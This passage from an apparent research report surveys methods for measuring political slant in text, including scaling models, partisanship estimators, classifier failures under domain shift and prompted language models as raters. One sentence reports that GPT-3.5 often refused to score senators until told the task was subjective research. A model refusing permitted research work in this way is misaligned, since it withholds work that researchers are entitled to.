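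Suppose that in a speech on gun control, θ is 10 and β is 0.2 for "constitution", so a neutral senator would use the word twice on average. If η is 0.7, a conservative at x = 1 would use it 2 × exp(0.7) ≈ 4 times and a liberal at x = −1 about once. "Violence" would have a negative η, and "gun" would have an η near zero because both sides use it. If the senator talks about guns for twice as long, θ and all the expected counts double, but the estimate of x should not change, because the model separates the amount of attention to a subject from the way an author discusses it.

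Vafa and colleagues compared the ideal points from text with ideal points from senators' votes. The table shows the correlations.

| Method | Speeches, 111th Senate | Speeches, 112th | Speeches, 113th | Tweets, 114th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordfish | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Wordshoal | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 | – |
| Text-based ideal points | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Wordshoal has no result for tweets because they don't belong to debates. Its result for the 113th Senate is worse than Wordfish's, so grouping texts by debate doesn't always help. The new model does best throughout, without any information on party or votes. This is good evidence that separating subject from wording brings a score closer to political position, at least for politicians. But votes are an imperfect measure of position. Bernie Sanders opposed a bill to limit surveillance because it didn't go far enough. Thirty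 Republicans also voted against it, almost all because they wanted no new limits, so his vote counts as a move to the right.

Even within a topic, a speaker's choice of subject can distort the model's estimate of their viewpoint. Jeff Sessions, a conservative senator, gave a speech attacking DACA, a programme that gave work permits to immigrants who had arrived illegally as children. Because liberals mention DACA much more often, the model's expected count for the word in that speech was 1.04 for the most liberal senator and 0.04 for the most conservative. Mentioning DACA therefore moved Sessions's estimated position towards the centre. Deb Fischer, a Republican, was the 11th most extreme senator by votes but only the 43rd by tweets, partly because she tweeted about equal pay for women.

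The model also gives each author a single ideal point for all topics. Vávra, Prostmaier and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *A Structural Text-Based Scaling Model for Analyzing Political Discourse*, and find that immigration and gun violence divided the parties most in the 114th Senate. They also find that a senator's gender affects their position on abortion, with women focusing more on women's health. This is partly a difference in what the senators discuss within the topic, so even their model doesn't fully separate subject from viewpoint.

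### How well a listener could guess the party

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) measured how differently two whole parties speak. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, they define partisanship as how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. The listener knows how often each party uses every phrase and starts with even odds. After hearing phrase j, the listener should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

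ρ_j = R_j / (R_j + D_j)

where R_j and D_j are the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose that phrase. Partisanship is the probability that the listener assigns to the speaker's true party, on average:

π = ½ Σ R_j × ρ_j + ½ Σ D_j × (1 − ρ_j)

π is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common. For example, when Republicans named the tax on inherited property in 2005, they said "death tax" 89% of the time and "estate tax" 11% of the time. Democrats said "death tax" 15% of the time and "estate tax" 85% of the time. If these were the only two phrases and the percentages were the true probabilities, ρ would be 0.85 for "death tax" and 0.12 for "estate tax", and π would be 0.77.

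Nobody knows the true probabilities, and using observed frequencies in the formula instead makes partisanship look too high. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat each pick 100 phrases at random from the same list of 10,000. On average, they will have about one phrase in common. Almost every phrase they pick will appear to belong to one party, and the formula will give about 0.995 when the true value is 0.5. More speech reduces the error, but Congress uses a very large number of phrases. Gentzkow and colleagues had 287 million uses of 508,352 two-word phrases, by 7,732 speakers between 1873 and 2016, and many of the phrases were still rare in any one session.

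They checked for this by randomly assigning a party to each speaker and repeating the calculation. The result should have been 0.5 in every session, because the made-up parties don't differ. The naive estimate was far above 0.5, and its error changed over time with the amount of speech. It followed nearly the same path as it did with the real parties. Someone who trusted it would conclude that language was much more partisan in the past than it is now. Leaving out the rarest 99% of phrases didn't fully solve the problem.

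They used two corrected estimators. The leave-out estimator takes the phrase frequencies from one speaker and calculates ρ from everyone else's speech:

π = ½ × (average over Republicans of Σ q_ij × ρ_j without i) + ½ × (average over Democrats of Σ q_ij × (1 − ρ_j without i))

Here q_ij is phrase j's share of speaker i's phrases. If a phrase looks Republican only because one senator kept repeating it, the repetition no longer helps the listener guess that senator's party.

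The other estimator, which they prefer, is a full model of phrase choice. Each phrase has a general popularity, adjustments for the speaker's state, region, gender, chamber and whether their party holds the majority, and a party effect φ. The fitting procedure chooses the values that best fit the phrase counts after subtracting a penalty proportional to the size of φ, so the party effect stays at zero unless the counts give enough evidence for it. The adjustments stop regional vocabulary from counting as partisan just because one party is stronger in the South.

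When speakers were assigned to parties at random, both estimators gave values close to 0.5. Gentzkow and colleagues also learned the partisanship of phrases from four fifths of the speakers and tested how well it predicted the party of the rest. The naive estimate greatly overstated the accuracy of these predictions, while the corrected estimates were about right.

The random-party check doesn't require politicians, so it would also work on a web corpus. If a researcher compares 500 pages labelled left with 500 labelled right, many phrases will occur in only one group by chance. Shuffling the labels and repeating the comparison shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

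A one-minute speech contains about 33 phrases once common words and procedural language are removed. Under the preferred estimator, a listener had a 54% chance of correctly guessing the speaker's party from such a speech in 1873–75 and a 57% chance in 1989–90, rising to 73% by 2007–09. The increase began around the 1994 election, when Republicans used focus groups to choose their wording. The researchers checked the measure against members' votes and found a correlation of 0.54 between more Republican speech and more conservative voting, which fell to 0.13 when they controlled for party. The measure is therefore much better at telling the parties apart than at finding the more extreme members of each.

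### The split within and between topics

Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics, such as taxes, immigration and defence, to separate subject from wording. Between-topic partisanship is how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from the topic of a phrase alone. Within-topic partisanship is how well the listener could guess the party from phrases on the same topic, averaged across topics and weighted by how often speakers discuss each one.

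A speaker's choice of topic revealed much less about their party than their choice of phrases within a topic. Most of the increase in partisanship since the 1990s was also within topics, and it was largest for immigration, crime and religion. Topic choice might reveal little even when the parties' priorities differ. If Republicans spent 60% of their time on taxes and 40% on labour, and Democrats did the opposite, the topic alone would give a partisanship of only 0.52.

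This result may not hold for the web. Members of Congress have to discuss whatever bill is before them, while a blogger can write about crime every day and never mention wages. Choice of topic could therefore reveal much more about a website's slant than about a senator's. The split between topic and wording also depends on how broad the topics are. In 2007–08, "American energy" was a strongly Republican phrase and "oil companies" a strongly Democratic one. If energy is treated as one broad topic, this counts as a difference in wording, even though one party was talking about supply and the other about the industry.

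### Subject and viewpoint in a corpus

Suppose two corpora consist only of pages on climate change and guns, and every page is either left-wing or right-wing. In both corpora, 70% of the climate pages and 30% of the gun pages are left-wing. Corpus A has equal numbers of climate and gun pages, so 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% of its pages are left-wing. Corpus B has 80% climate pages and 20% gun pages, so 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% are left-wing. Corpus B looks more left-wing, although its pages on each topic have the same mix of views as those in Corpus A.

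Corpus C has the same subjects as B, but its pages lean further right within each topic.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages about climate / guns | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Climate pages that are left | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Gun pages that are left | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| All pages that are left | 50% | 62% | 52% |
| Left-to-right ratio | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| Left share with A's mix of subjects | 50% | 50% | 40% |

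On the overall share, C is slightly to the left of A, even though it is ten points to the right on both topics. The difference between two corpora splits exactly into two parts:

difference = Σ (change in topic's share of pages × average left share in topic) + Σ (average share of pages × change in left share in topic)

"Average" means the average of the two corpora. Between A and C, the subject part is 0.3 × 65% − 0.3 × 25% = +12 points. The viewpoint part is 0.65 × (−10) + 0.35 × (−10) = −10 points. The two parts add up to the 2 points in the table. Between A and B, the subject part is 12 points and the viewpoint part is zero.

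The split between subject and viewpoint depends on how the topics are divided. Suppose half the gun pages in A are about mass shootings, of which 50% are left-leaning, and half are about self-defence, of which 10% are left-leaning. That gives the 30% in the table. If C has the same left-leaning share within each of these topics but only a quarter of its gun pages are about shootings, its overall share on guns is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. With the narrower topics, the entire difference between A and C on guns is a difference in subject. No level of division is obviously correct, so a within-topic figure means little without the list of topics used to calculate it.

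### Whether choice of subject is slant

One view is that choosing a subject is a way of taking sides, so a measure of slant should include the choice of subject. *A dynamic state space model of coded political texts* notes that researchers generally assume political actors reveal their positions partly by mentioning some topics more than others. Party platforms offer some support. The 1948 Democratic platform called for raising the minimum wage from 40 to 75 cents an hour. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that the Republican platform that year didn't mention the minimum wage. A method that compares only how the two parties discuss the minimum wage would have no Republican passage to compare with the Democratic one. Similarly, a website that reports crimes by immigrants and nothing else about immigration has a clear slant, even if it reports each crime in neutral words.

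The opposing view is that a measure of slant should correct for the mix of subjects. In a training corpus, that mix depends on the crawl, the quality filter and the mixing step, and the people who set these up may have had no political aim. A corpus might have more climate pages only because a developer wanted more science. This correction also makes a change in the score easier to interpret. If a new filter moves a corpus from 50% to 62% left, the developer needs to know whether it removed gun pages or right-wing opinions, because the remedies are different.

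These positions suit different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone who wants to describe what a corpus draws attention to should count the subjects. But the overall share is a poor guide to what a model will learn about a specific policy. Corpora A and B contain the same mix of views on guns, but B has fewer gun pages. If a model's answers about guns depend mainly on pages about guns, the 12-point difference between A and B is irrelevant to those answers. If political views carry over from one subject to another during training, the difference could matter. An audit can avoid the choice by reporting both the overall share and the share at a common mix of subjects.

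### What web pages lack

The methods built for politicians need information that an anonymous web page doesn't have.

| Method | What it needs | What a web corpus offers |
|---|---|---|
| Wordscores | Texts of the same kind with known positions | Many kinds of text, with no known positions |
| Wordfish | Texts on the same issues in the same style | Subjects and styles that vary from page to page |
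| Wordshoal | Named speakers in shared debates | No debates and usually no named author |
| Text-based ideal points | An author for each text, preferably with many texts | A web address, which may identify a publisher |
| Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy's model | The party of each speaker | No party labels |

D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) came closest to doing without this information in *Machine-Learning media bias*. They collected about three million articles that 100 news sources published in 2019 and 2020, deleted direct quotations and sorted the articles by topic with a classifier. Within each topic, they looked for phrases that help identify an article's newspaper. They discarded phrases that had more than 90% of their uses in one newspaper, such as the name of a CNBC programme, and screened the best 1,000 remaining phrases by hand. They then fitted a Poisson model similar to Wordfish, but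 with newspapers in place of documents and more than one dimension.

Although the model used no party labels or newspaper ratings, its main dimension in articles about Black Lives Matter separated newspapers that the rating company AllSides calls left from those it calls right. PJ Media, a right-wing site, used "riots" 0.97 times per article, and the *New York Times* used it 0.02 times. Newspapers' positions on this topic correlated at 0.90 with their positions on abortion and at 0.78 with their positions on guns. This is fairly strong evidence that scoring within topics can recover a left-right scale from news.

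D'Alonzo and Tegmark's method doesn't always separate left from right. On military spending, it mainly separated outlets that generally accept official claims from those that challenge them, and it placed CNN close to Fox News. D'Alonzo and Tegmark needed outside ratings to interpret the dimensions. The method also placed *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, on the right because it often uses the word "socialism", which right-wing outlets use as an insult. The error over Sessions and DACA was of the same kind. They acknowledge that differences in subject can still obscure political differences when a topic is too broad.

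On a web corpus, the method could probably work for large news publishers, but most domains have far too few pages to meet the threshold used in the original plots, which was at least 200 uses of the selected phrases in a topic. Web pages about guns also come from shops, hunting forums, courts and newspapers, and the largest differences in their wording would probably reflect the type of site. A model that extracts the main dimension of variation would then capture genre instead of politics.

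A more practical method keeps only the sorting by topic. A classifier sorts the documents, a rater labels each one left, right or neutral, and the researcher compares corpora using the same mix of topics for each, as in the last row of the table above. This doesn't require known authors, parties or debates. The topics must be fairly narrow, because a single "Politics" category like the one in Dolma 3 would put guns and abortion together. The rater must also judge views rather than subjects, because sorting by topic can't correct a wrong label.

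## Tests of slant raters on unfamiliar text

After sorting web pages by topic, a researcher still needs a rater to label each page left, right or neutral. The usual rater is a trained classifier, a program that learns from thousands of labelled texts which words and patterns go with each label. Large collections of individually labelled texts are rare, so the training examples mostly come from sources whose slant is already known, such as politicians' speeches or articles from rated newspapers. An audit of a web corpus therefore involves domain shift, which means the rater has learned from one kind of text and must label another. Several teams have measured how much worse raters perform under this shift.

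### From Congress to news sites and wikis

Yan, Lavoie and Das (2017), in *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, collected three kinds of American political text: speeches from the Congressional Record for 2005 to 2014, labeled by the speaker's party; articles from the left-leaning website Salon and the right-leaning website Townhall; and political pages from two online encyclopedias, the liberal RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia. Their main classifier counted two-word phrases and weighted each one by how strongly it pointed to one side.

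They report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen conservative text as more conservative than a randomly chosen liberal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
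| Wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The classifier does well on the kind of text it was trained on but often does no better than guessing on other kinds. Changes in vocabulary over time can't explain this, because the training and test texts always came from the same year. A technique for adapting classifiers to new text raised the scores by 0.06 at most.

Yan and colleagues also used the three versions of the classifier to rank the 500 most active Wikipedia administrators from liberal to conservative, based on what they had added to pages about American politics. The three rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.01. The administrator that the Congress version ranked most liberal came 282nd in the news version and 487th in the wiki version. A researcher with only one version would have had a complete ranking and no sign that it was unreliable. Wikipedia asks for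 neutral writing, so there may have been little slant to find.

One explanation is that the classifiers picked up accidental features of their training text, and another is that "liberal" means something different in each collection. To test the second explanation, the researchers added congressional speeches to a training set of Salon and Townhall articles. If liberal and conservative text differed in the same way in both collections, the speeches should have helped or at least done no harm. They never helped, and they made the classifier worse once it had at least a tenth of the Salon and Townhall articles to learn from. Telling Salon from Townhall is therefore a different task from telling Democrats from Republicans. House style probably explains part of the difference, because each side of the news collection is a single website.

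The loss also depends on the topic. *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, a follow-up by Yan, Das and colleagues, sorted the texts into 40 topics, trained a separate classifier for each, and ranked the topics by how well the classifiers did within Congress. On Salon and Townhall, a classifier trained on Congress had an AUC of 0.82 for the top five topics, which included taxes, health insurance, climate change and the Middle East, and 0.64 for the bottom five, which included abortion. The ranking needs only congressional labels, so an auditor could use it to choose topics without labelling any web pages.

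The same paper contains the best result for a change of genre. A classifier trained on House members' speeches predicted their party from their press releases with an AUC of 0.99. Conditions were very favourable, because the researchers pooled all of each member's text and the same members appeared in both collections. The classifier could therefore also use members' personal vocabulary and the names of places they represent. Within each party, the scores barely predicted who voted more conservatively.

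### Length and genre

A change of genre often changes the length of the texts too. Biessmann (2016), in *Automating Political Bias Prediction*, separated the two effects using a classifier trained to recognise which of five parties a speech came from in the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament. The classifier had an F1 of 0.62 on other speeches, but 0.30 on single manifesto sentences, half of which had no more than 12 words. Biessmann then joined each party's manifesto sentences on the same broad topic into one long text, and the F1 rose to 0.86.

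This suggests that the short sentences caused most of the loss, although there were only 36 long texts. The result was also weaker for the next parliamentary term, with an F1 of 0.65 on speeches, 0.32 on sentences and 0.55 on the long texts. The classifier assigned all eight of the Green Party's long texts to the two governing parties. Biessmann attributes this to the government having adopted Green policies. He also found that governing parties used more positive words in their speeches, so the classifier may have partly learned who was in power. A manifesto describes its party's own plans, so even an opposition manifesto may sound like a government speech. Biessmann cites an earlier study by Hirst and colleagues, which found that a party classifier relied more on the language of attack and defence than on ideological vocabulary.

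Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli tested an easier task, sorting statements by topic. *Classifying multilingual party manifestos* (Aßenmacher, Sauter and Heumann, 2023) describes the experiment and repeats it with newer methods. The original classifier learned from 115,410 manifesto statements from seven English-speaking countries, with each statement assigned to one of eight topics, such as "economy". Its accuracy was 0.641 on other manifesto statements and 0.507 on speeches in the New Zealand parliament. With 44 narrower topics, accuracy was 0.538 on manifesto statements and 0.410 on the speeches.

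Aßenmacher and colleagues replaced the word counts with BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of text. Accuracy rose to 0.698 on manifestos and 0.561 on speeches, but the drop from manifestos to speeches was just as large. Part of the drop came from a different mix of subjects. About 57% of the manifesto statements were about welfare or the economy, while "political system" was the most common label for the speeches. The classifier also mislabeled many speeches on other subjects as "political system". An auditor who sorts web pages by topic before comparing their slant would have to allow for errors like these.

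### Politicians and ordinary people

Most people who write on the web are not politicians, and classifiers of political orientation have been much less accurate on ordinary Twitter users than on politicians. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) found that published accuracies were nearly 30% higher than researchers should expect for general Twitter users, because earlier studies tested their classifiers on unrepresentative accounts. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) summarises the result as over 90% accuracy for politicians and politically vocal users, but barely 65% for regular users.

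A Polish experiment tested the opposite transfer, from ordinary people to politicians. Baran, Kajstura and colleagues (2022), in *Does Twitter know your political views?*, collected 186,868 tweets from 9,837 users and labelled each user with the party whose politicians' tweets they had liked most often. These labels matched human judgements for 95% of the users that people checked. A classifier trained on the tweets had an F1 of 0.64 on single tweets from other users and 0.35 on politicians' profiles. The real loss is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because a profile combines many tweets and should be easier to classify. For ordinary users with clear preferences, combining 13 tweets gave an F1 of 0.85.

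The classifier also did badly on new subjects. Baran and colleagues trained it on three of four controversial topics and tested it on the fourth. Its F1 score ranged from 0.40 when abortion was held out to 0.48 when the European Union was. The texts' authors, platform and period were the same, so the change of subject alone caused the drop. A web corpus covers far more than four political subjects, and a rater will have seen few or no examples of many of them.

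### Period and country

Changes over time affect party classifiers much more than topic classifiers. In *Read My Lips*, Sapiro-Gheiler (2018) trained classifiers to predict US senators' parties from their word counts. He trained each classifier on one two-year session between 1995 and 2014 and tested it on all the others. The classifier trained on 1995–96 was 71% accurate in that session but 50% accurate, no better than guessing, in 2013–14.

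Another kind of classifier, a decision tree, sorts senators using a series of yes-or-no questions about how often they use certain words. The tree trained on the 2005–06 session was 88% accurate in that session but 34% accurate in the next, after Democrats took control of the Senate. Sapiro-Gheiler suggests that words like "budget" may go with the majority and "veto" with the minority, in which case they become associated with the other party when control changes. Classifiers that combined evidence from more words fell below 50% accuracy less often.

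Aßenmacher and colleagues trained a smaller version of BERT to classify statements in English-language manifestos by topic. After training on manifestos up to 2018, it had an accuracy of 0.687 on manifestos from the same years and 0.678 on those from 2019 to 2022. The later period included the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but the model had to identify only the topic, and a statement about unemployment is about the economy whichever party makes it.

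They also measured accuracy with a whole country left out of the training set. For the English-speaking countries, average accuracy was 0.60, and it was lowest for the United States at 0.57. For Canadian manifestos in French it was 0.46, compared with 0.61 on a random sample of French-language manifestos. These losses occurred within one language and one genre. The loss may be larger for ratings of political leaning, because the same policy can be controversial in one country and accepted by every party in another.

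### Learning the outlet instead of the ideology

A classifier can also score well on familiar text by recognising the source. Most collections of labelled news give every article its publisher's rating, which this report calls an outlet label. Suppose that every article from one left-wing site ends with the same request for donations. If a researcher splits the articles at random, some from that site will be in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier can then label the test articles correctly from the request alone, without learning anything about politics. According to Volf and Simko, Baly and colleagues showed in 2020 that classifiers of political leaning pick up characteristics of particular outlets. Volf and Simko warn that their own models may have the same fault. A better test uses articles from outlets that do not appear in the training set.

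Baly and colleagues also compared outlet labels with labels that people gave to individual articles, and the two differed for only 3.11% of articles. Volf and Simko take this as evidence that outlet labels are accurate enough to use. The figure is reassuring for political news of the kind that rating companies assess, but it doesn't apply to a recipe or a football report on the same website. Even with correct labels, a classifier can still learn something other than slant.

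### Twelve datasets compared

Volf and Simko ran the broadest test of classifiers of political leaning, using 12 English-language American datasets. Seven contain news, and the others contain politicians' tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and two sets of statements written by GPT-4. The news labels come from the ratings company AllSides, and most apply to a whole outlet rather than a single article. Five datasets have only left and right labels, while the rest also have a centre label.

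In the "leave-one-in" test, each classifier trained on up to 2,000 texts from one dataset and was tested on that dataset and on the others. The test covered every dataset and four pretrained neural networks, including POLITICS, which had received extra training on political news. The table gives the average F1 as a percentage. Guessing would score about 33 with three labels and 50 with two.

| Starting model | Three labels: same dataset | Three labels: other datasets | Two labels: same dataset | Two labels: other datasets |
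|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71 | 38 | 86 | 49 |
| RoBERTa | 75 | 36 | 87 | 52 |
| DeBERTa | 74 | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| POLITICS | 81 | 46 | 88 | 63 |

Except for POLITICS, the classifiers performed close to chance on unfamiliar datasets. For example, those trained on podcast descriptions scored over 99 on other podcast descriptions, but three of the four scored 45 or less on other datasets. They had probably learned to recognise the shows, whose hosts and slogans recur across episodes.

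In the "leave-one-out" test, a rater is trained on every dataset but one and tested on the one left out. Volf and Simko dropped two of the news datasets because they shared many articles with each other and with a third. With 2,000 texts from each remaining dataset, POLITICS averaged 83 on the datasets it had trained on and 61 on the one left out. With up to 10,000 texts each and better training settings, its average on the left-out dataset rose to 64, and a larger version of DeBERTa reached 66. The table breaks down these last two averages.

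| Missing dataset | Labels | POLITICS | Large DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 statements on ideologies | 2 | 87 | 96 |
| Podcast descriptions | 2 | 79 | 91 |
| Media political stance (news) | 2 | 73 | 78 |
| Party platforms | 2 | 70 | 75 |
| Politicians' tweets | 2 | 62 | 71 |
| Article bias prediction (news) | 3 | 63 | 64 |
| BIGNEWSBLN (news) | 3 | 61 | 52 |
| Common Crawl news | 3 | 58 | 46 |
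| GPT-4 statements on bias | 3 | 46 | 46 |
| Qbias (short news texts) | 3 | 43 | 42 |

Varied training text clearly helps. But most of the high scores are for datasets without a centre label, and a web corpus is mostly neutral text. The classifiers would probably score lower on a new kind of text than they do in this table. During training, the researchers kept the version of each classifier that did best on a sample from the dataset left out of training, which an auditor without labels can't do. The news datasets also use the same company's ratings, so a left-out news dataset probably shares some outlets with the others.

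Volf and Simko trained their final classifiers on all ten datasets, and the two averaged 84 and 87. These scores are for new texts from the same ten datasets, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would rate a forum post or a charity's website. The larger classifier also reads only the first 256 tokens of a document, while the news articles in most of the datasets average over 500 words. Volf and Simko found that this limit made no measurable difference, perhaps because a news article's slant is clear early on, which may not be true of a long web page.

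### A political dataset that was mostly not about politics

A leaning classifier with only left and right labels must choose one of them even for a recipe, so an auditor first needs a filter that identifies political text. The best filter that Volf and Simko tested, Political DEBATE, was 90% accurate on a mixture of all their datasets. They had labeled every text in the 12 leaning datasets as political, but the filter classified only 33% of the texts in the dataset made from Common Crawl news as political. They examined the rejected texts and found that most weren't about politics.

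The dataset's creators labelled each article with the slant rating of its outlet. A classifier trained on these labels would therefore learn to rate a weather report as left-wing or right-wing depending on who published it. Volf and Simko used the filter to remove non-political texts, but only where its confidence was above 0.99, to avoid removing political ones by mistake. This was a weak safeguard, because they also report that the filter's confidence exceeds 0.99 in 90% of cases.

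Filters that detect political text handle unfamiliar datasets better than classifiers that rate its leaning. In a leave-one-out test on 28 datasets, a filter based on POLITICS scored 98 on familiar datasets and 93 on the one left out of training. But because political pages are rare on the web, a filter that wrongly accepts even 5% of other pages may pass more non-political pages than political ones to the leaning classifier. The filter also detects political subjects, not opinions, so it accepts a neutral encyclopedia entry about an election.

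A filter that selects text by topic can itself be slanted. Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020), in *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*, asked experts for keywords to find tweets about immigration and gun control. They checked who used each keyword in 7 million tweets by people who followed either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, but not both. About three quarters of the keywords leaned to one side. Clinton's followers used "undocumented immigrant" more, and Trump's used "illegal alien" more. When the researchers trained filters on tweets with only one side's keywords, the filters picked up some of the slant, and BERT did so more than two simpler models. Such a filter distorts the left-to-right ratio before any rater labels a page, in the same way that a rater with unequal recall would.

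### Asking a language model

A prompted language model doesn't need labelled examples. The researcher describes the task in ordinary words, adds the document and asks for a label or a score. O'Hagan and Schein (2024) tried this in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using negative scores for left and positive scores for right.

They first gave GPT-3.5 only the names of the US senators in the Congress that began in January 2015 and asked for a score for each. Because the order of the names could affect the scores, they repeated the request with many random orders and averaged the results. They also had to tell the model that the task was subjective and only for research, because it often refused otherwise. The scores correlated at 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard scale based on senators' recorded votes. Much of that correlation comes from the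 difference between Democrats and Republicans, but the correlations within the two parties were still 0.83 and 0.72.

This is strong agreement, but the model had only names to judge, so it could rely on everything it had learned about Bernie Sanders or Susan Collins. O'Hagan and Schein then had it score 250 tweets by each senator. They asked the model whether each tweet was ideological and, if so, to explain its reasoning before giving a score. The senators' average tweet scores correlated at 0.94 with the scores the model had given to their names. Without the explanations, the two sets of scores did not correspond for Republicans, so the wording of the request made a large difference.

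The 0.94 mostly shows that the model's scores are consistent with each other. The task was fairly easy, because the tweets came from politicians and each senator's score averaged many of them. The model may also have seen some of the tweets during training. To rule out memorisation, O'Hagan and Schein wrote new examples. In one, an organiser shares a playlist for a march, and the number of songs varies from 1480 to 1490. GPT-3.5's score moved sharply at 1488, which is a neo-Nazi code. In another, a parent complains about a community garden in one of 24 ways, and GPT-4's scores closely matched the researchers' own impressions. These examples show that a model can detect politics without partisan vocabulary, which a phrase index can't do, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary text.

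Wu and colleagues, whose work O'Hagan and Schein compare with their own, asked a model only which of two senators was more liberal. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each senator a score so that

P(A is judged more liberal than B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If the model picks A in 80% of comparisons, a is higher than b by log 4, or about 1.39. Comparisons avoid the problem that a score of −4 may mean different things in different answers. But they are harder to use for a corpus. A sample of 10,000 pages has about 50 million possible pairs, and it makes no sense to ask whether a recipe is more liberal than a football report.

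### Names and the model's own leaning

GPT-3.5 could place senators by name alone, so when a page names its author or publisher, a language model's label may reflect that name's reputation as well as the text. The name can help with an ambiguous page, but it can also repeat the problem with outlets, since a moderate article on a conservative site may get a "right" label because of where it appeared. A simple check is to have the model label each page with and without the names of people, parties and publishers, and count how many labels change. O'Hagan and Schein mention that language models are known to be sensitive to irrelevant details and small changes in wording, but their experiments didn't vary the name attached to a text.

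They also list the political slant of language models as a reason for caution. Their comparison with voting records can't measure how this slant affects the scores, because shifting every senator's score left by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. A rater with this error could rank texts correctly and still give the wrong ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text in a corpus.

### A judge that learned from the web

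Using a language model to measure web text is partly circular, because the model learned what counts as left, right or neutral largely from web text. Suppose a corpus has 300 strongly left pages, 200 mildly left, 100 mildly right and 100 strongly right. If the rater places the neutral point between mildly left and mildly right, the left-to-right ratio is 500/200 = 2.5. A model that learned from similarly slanted text may treat the mildly left pages as ordinary and label them neutral. The measured ratio would then be 300/200 = 1.5, which understates the slant. A model could also overstate the slant, for instance if it has learned to treat certain subjects as left-wing whatever a page says about them.

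Taking a majority vote among several language models doesn't solve this, because they have learned from much of the same text. Testing a rater on examples written by a language model doesn't solve it either. Volf and Simko's classifiers scored up to 96 on GPT-4's statements about ideologies without having trained on them, but classifiers trained only on those statements averaged 57 or less on other datasets. GPT-4's left-wing and right-wing statements were apparently much easier to tell apart than real political text.

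Human labels provide an outside check if people label a random sample of the corpus itself. They can reveal the rater's recall r and its false positive rate f, the share of other pages that it wrongly labels left. If the rater labels a share m of all pages left, the corrected share is

t = (m − f) / (r − f)

For example, if a rater labels 2.5% of pages left-wing, detects 60% of the pages that really are, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the corrected share is (2.5 − 1)/(60 − 1), or about 2.5%. If the false positive rate is really 2%, the corrected share falls to 0.5/58, or about 0.9%. The correction is therefore very sensitive to errors on neutral pages, which make up most of a web corpus. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 human-labelled pages that aren't left-wing. A few hundred labels can be enough to identify a bad rater, but not to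 correct a small share accurately.

Human labels also depend on who assigns them. Yan and colleagues write that only people with substantial political experience can reliably identify a text's ideology. The three people who checked Baran and colleagues' labels could see users' tweets, biographies, pictures and followers, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who reads a single anonymous page has much less information. Most importantly, human labels can replace the model's neutral point with the labellers', but they can't show that either is correct. An auditor could recruit labellers from both political sides and report how much the ratio changes between the two groups.

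### Which shifts cost most

The experiments use different tasks and scores, so their losses can only be ranked roughly. One way to compare them is by how much of a classifier's advantage over guessing disappears. Moving a classifier from Congress to news sites removed about half of this advantage, and moving one from Congress to wikis removed all of it. With three labels, Volf and Simko's best starting model lost nearly three quarters of its advantage when trained on a single dataset of political leaning and tested on the others. Changes of genre therefore seem to cause the largest losses, but they usually involve new authors, subjects and lengths as well. Biessmann's experiment is the only one here that isolates length, and it suggests that very short texts can account for most of the loss.

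Raters are also much less accurate when they move from text by politicians to text by ordinary people, or the reverse. The effect of time depends on the task. Topic labels held up well for four years, while party labels could reverse after one election. The experiments across countries measured only topics, so they don't show how well an American classifier of political leaning works on British or Indian pages in English.

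The evidence is thinnest for the text that makes up most of a web corpus. None of these teams tested a slant rater on a random sample of shop pages, forum threads, personal blogs and charity websites, where the genre, author, subject, length, period and country can all be unfamiliar at once. Prompted language models may perform better because they were trained on all these kinds of text, but O'Hagan and Schein tested them on politicians and invented examples.

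## Audits that label the sources of web text

A researcher can estimate the slant of a web corpus from the addresses of its documents alone, which most web corpora store. A short program can reduce each address to its domain, such as cnn.com, look the domain up in a list of rated outlets, and add the document or its token count to a total for left, neutral or right. This takes far less computation than running a language model on every page, and it avoids the errors that classifiers make on unfamiliar text. But it assumes that each document has the same leaning as its publisher, and the result depends heavily on the list.

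### Editorial ratings and audience scores

The website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates the politics of over 9,200 sources from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), a study that used these ratings, an outlet's positions on economic policy and social values each make up 35% of this score, and the balance of its news reporting and the bias of its editorials each make up 15%. MBFC rates factual reporting separately, but one-sidedness makes up 10% of that rating, so a very partisan outlet can get a lower factual rating even if its facts are right. AllSides also rates outlets but covers fewer.

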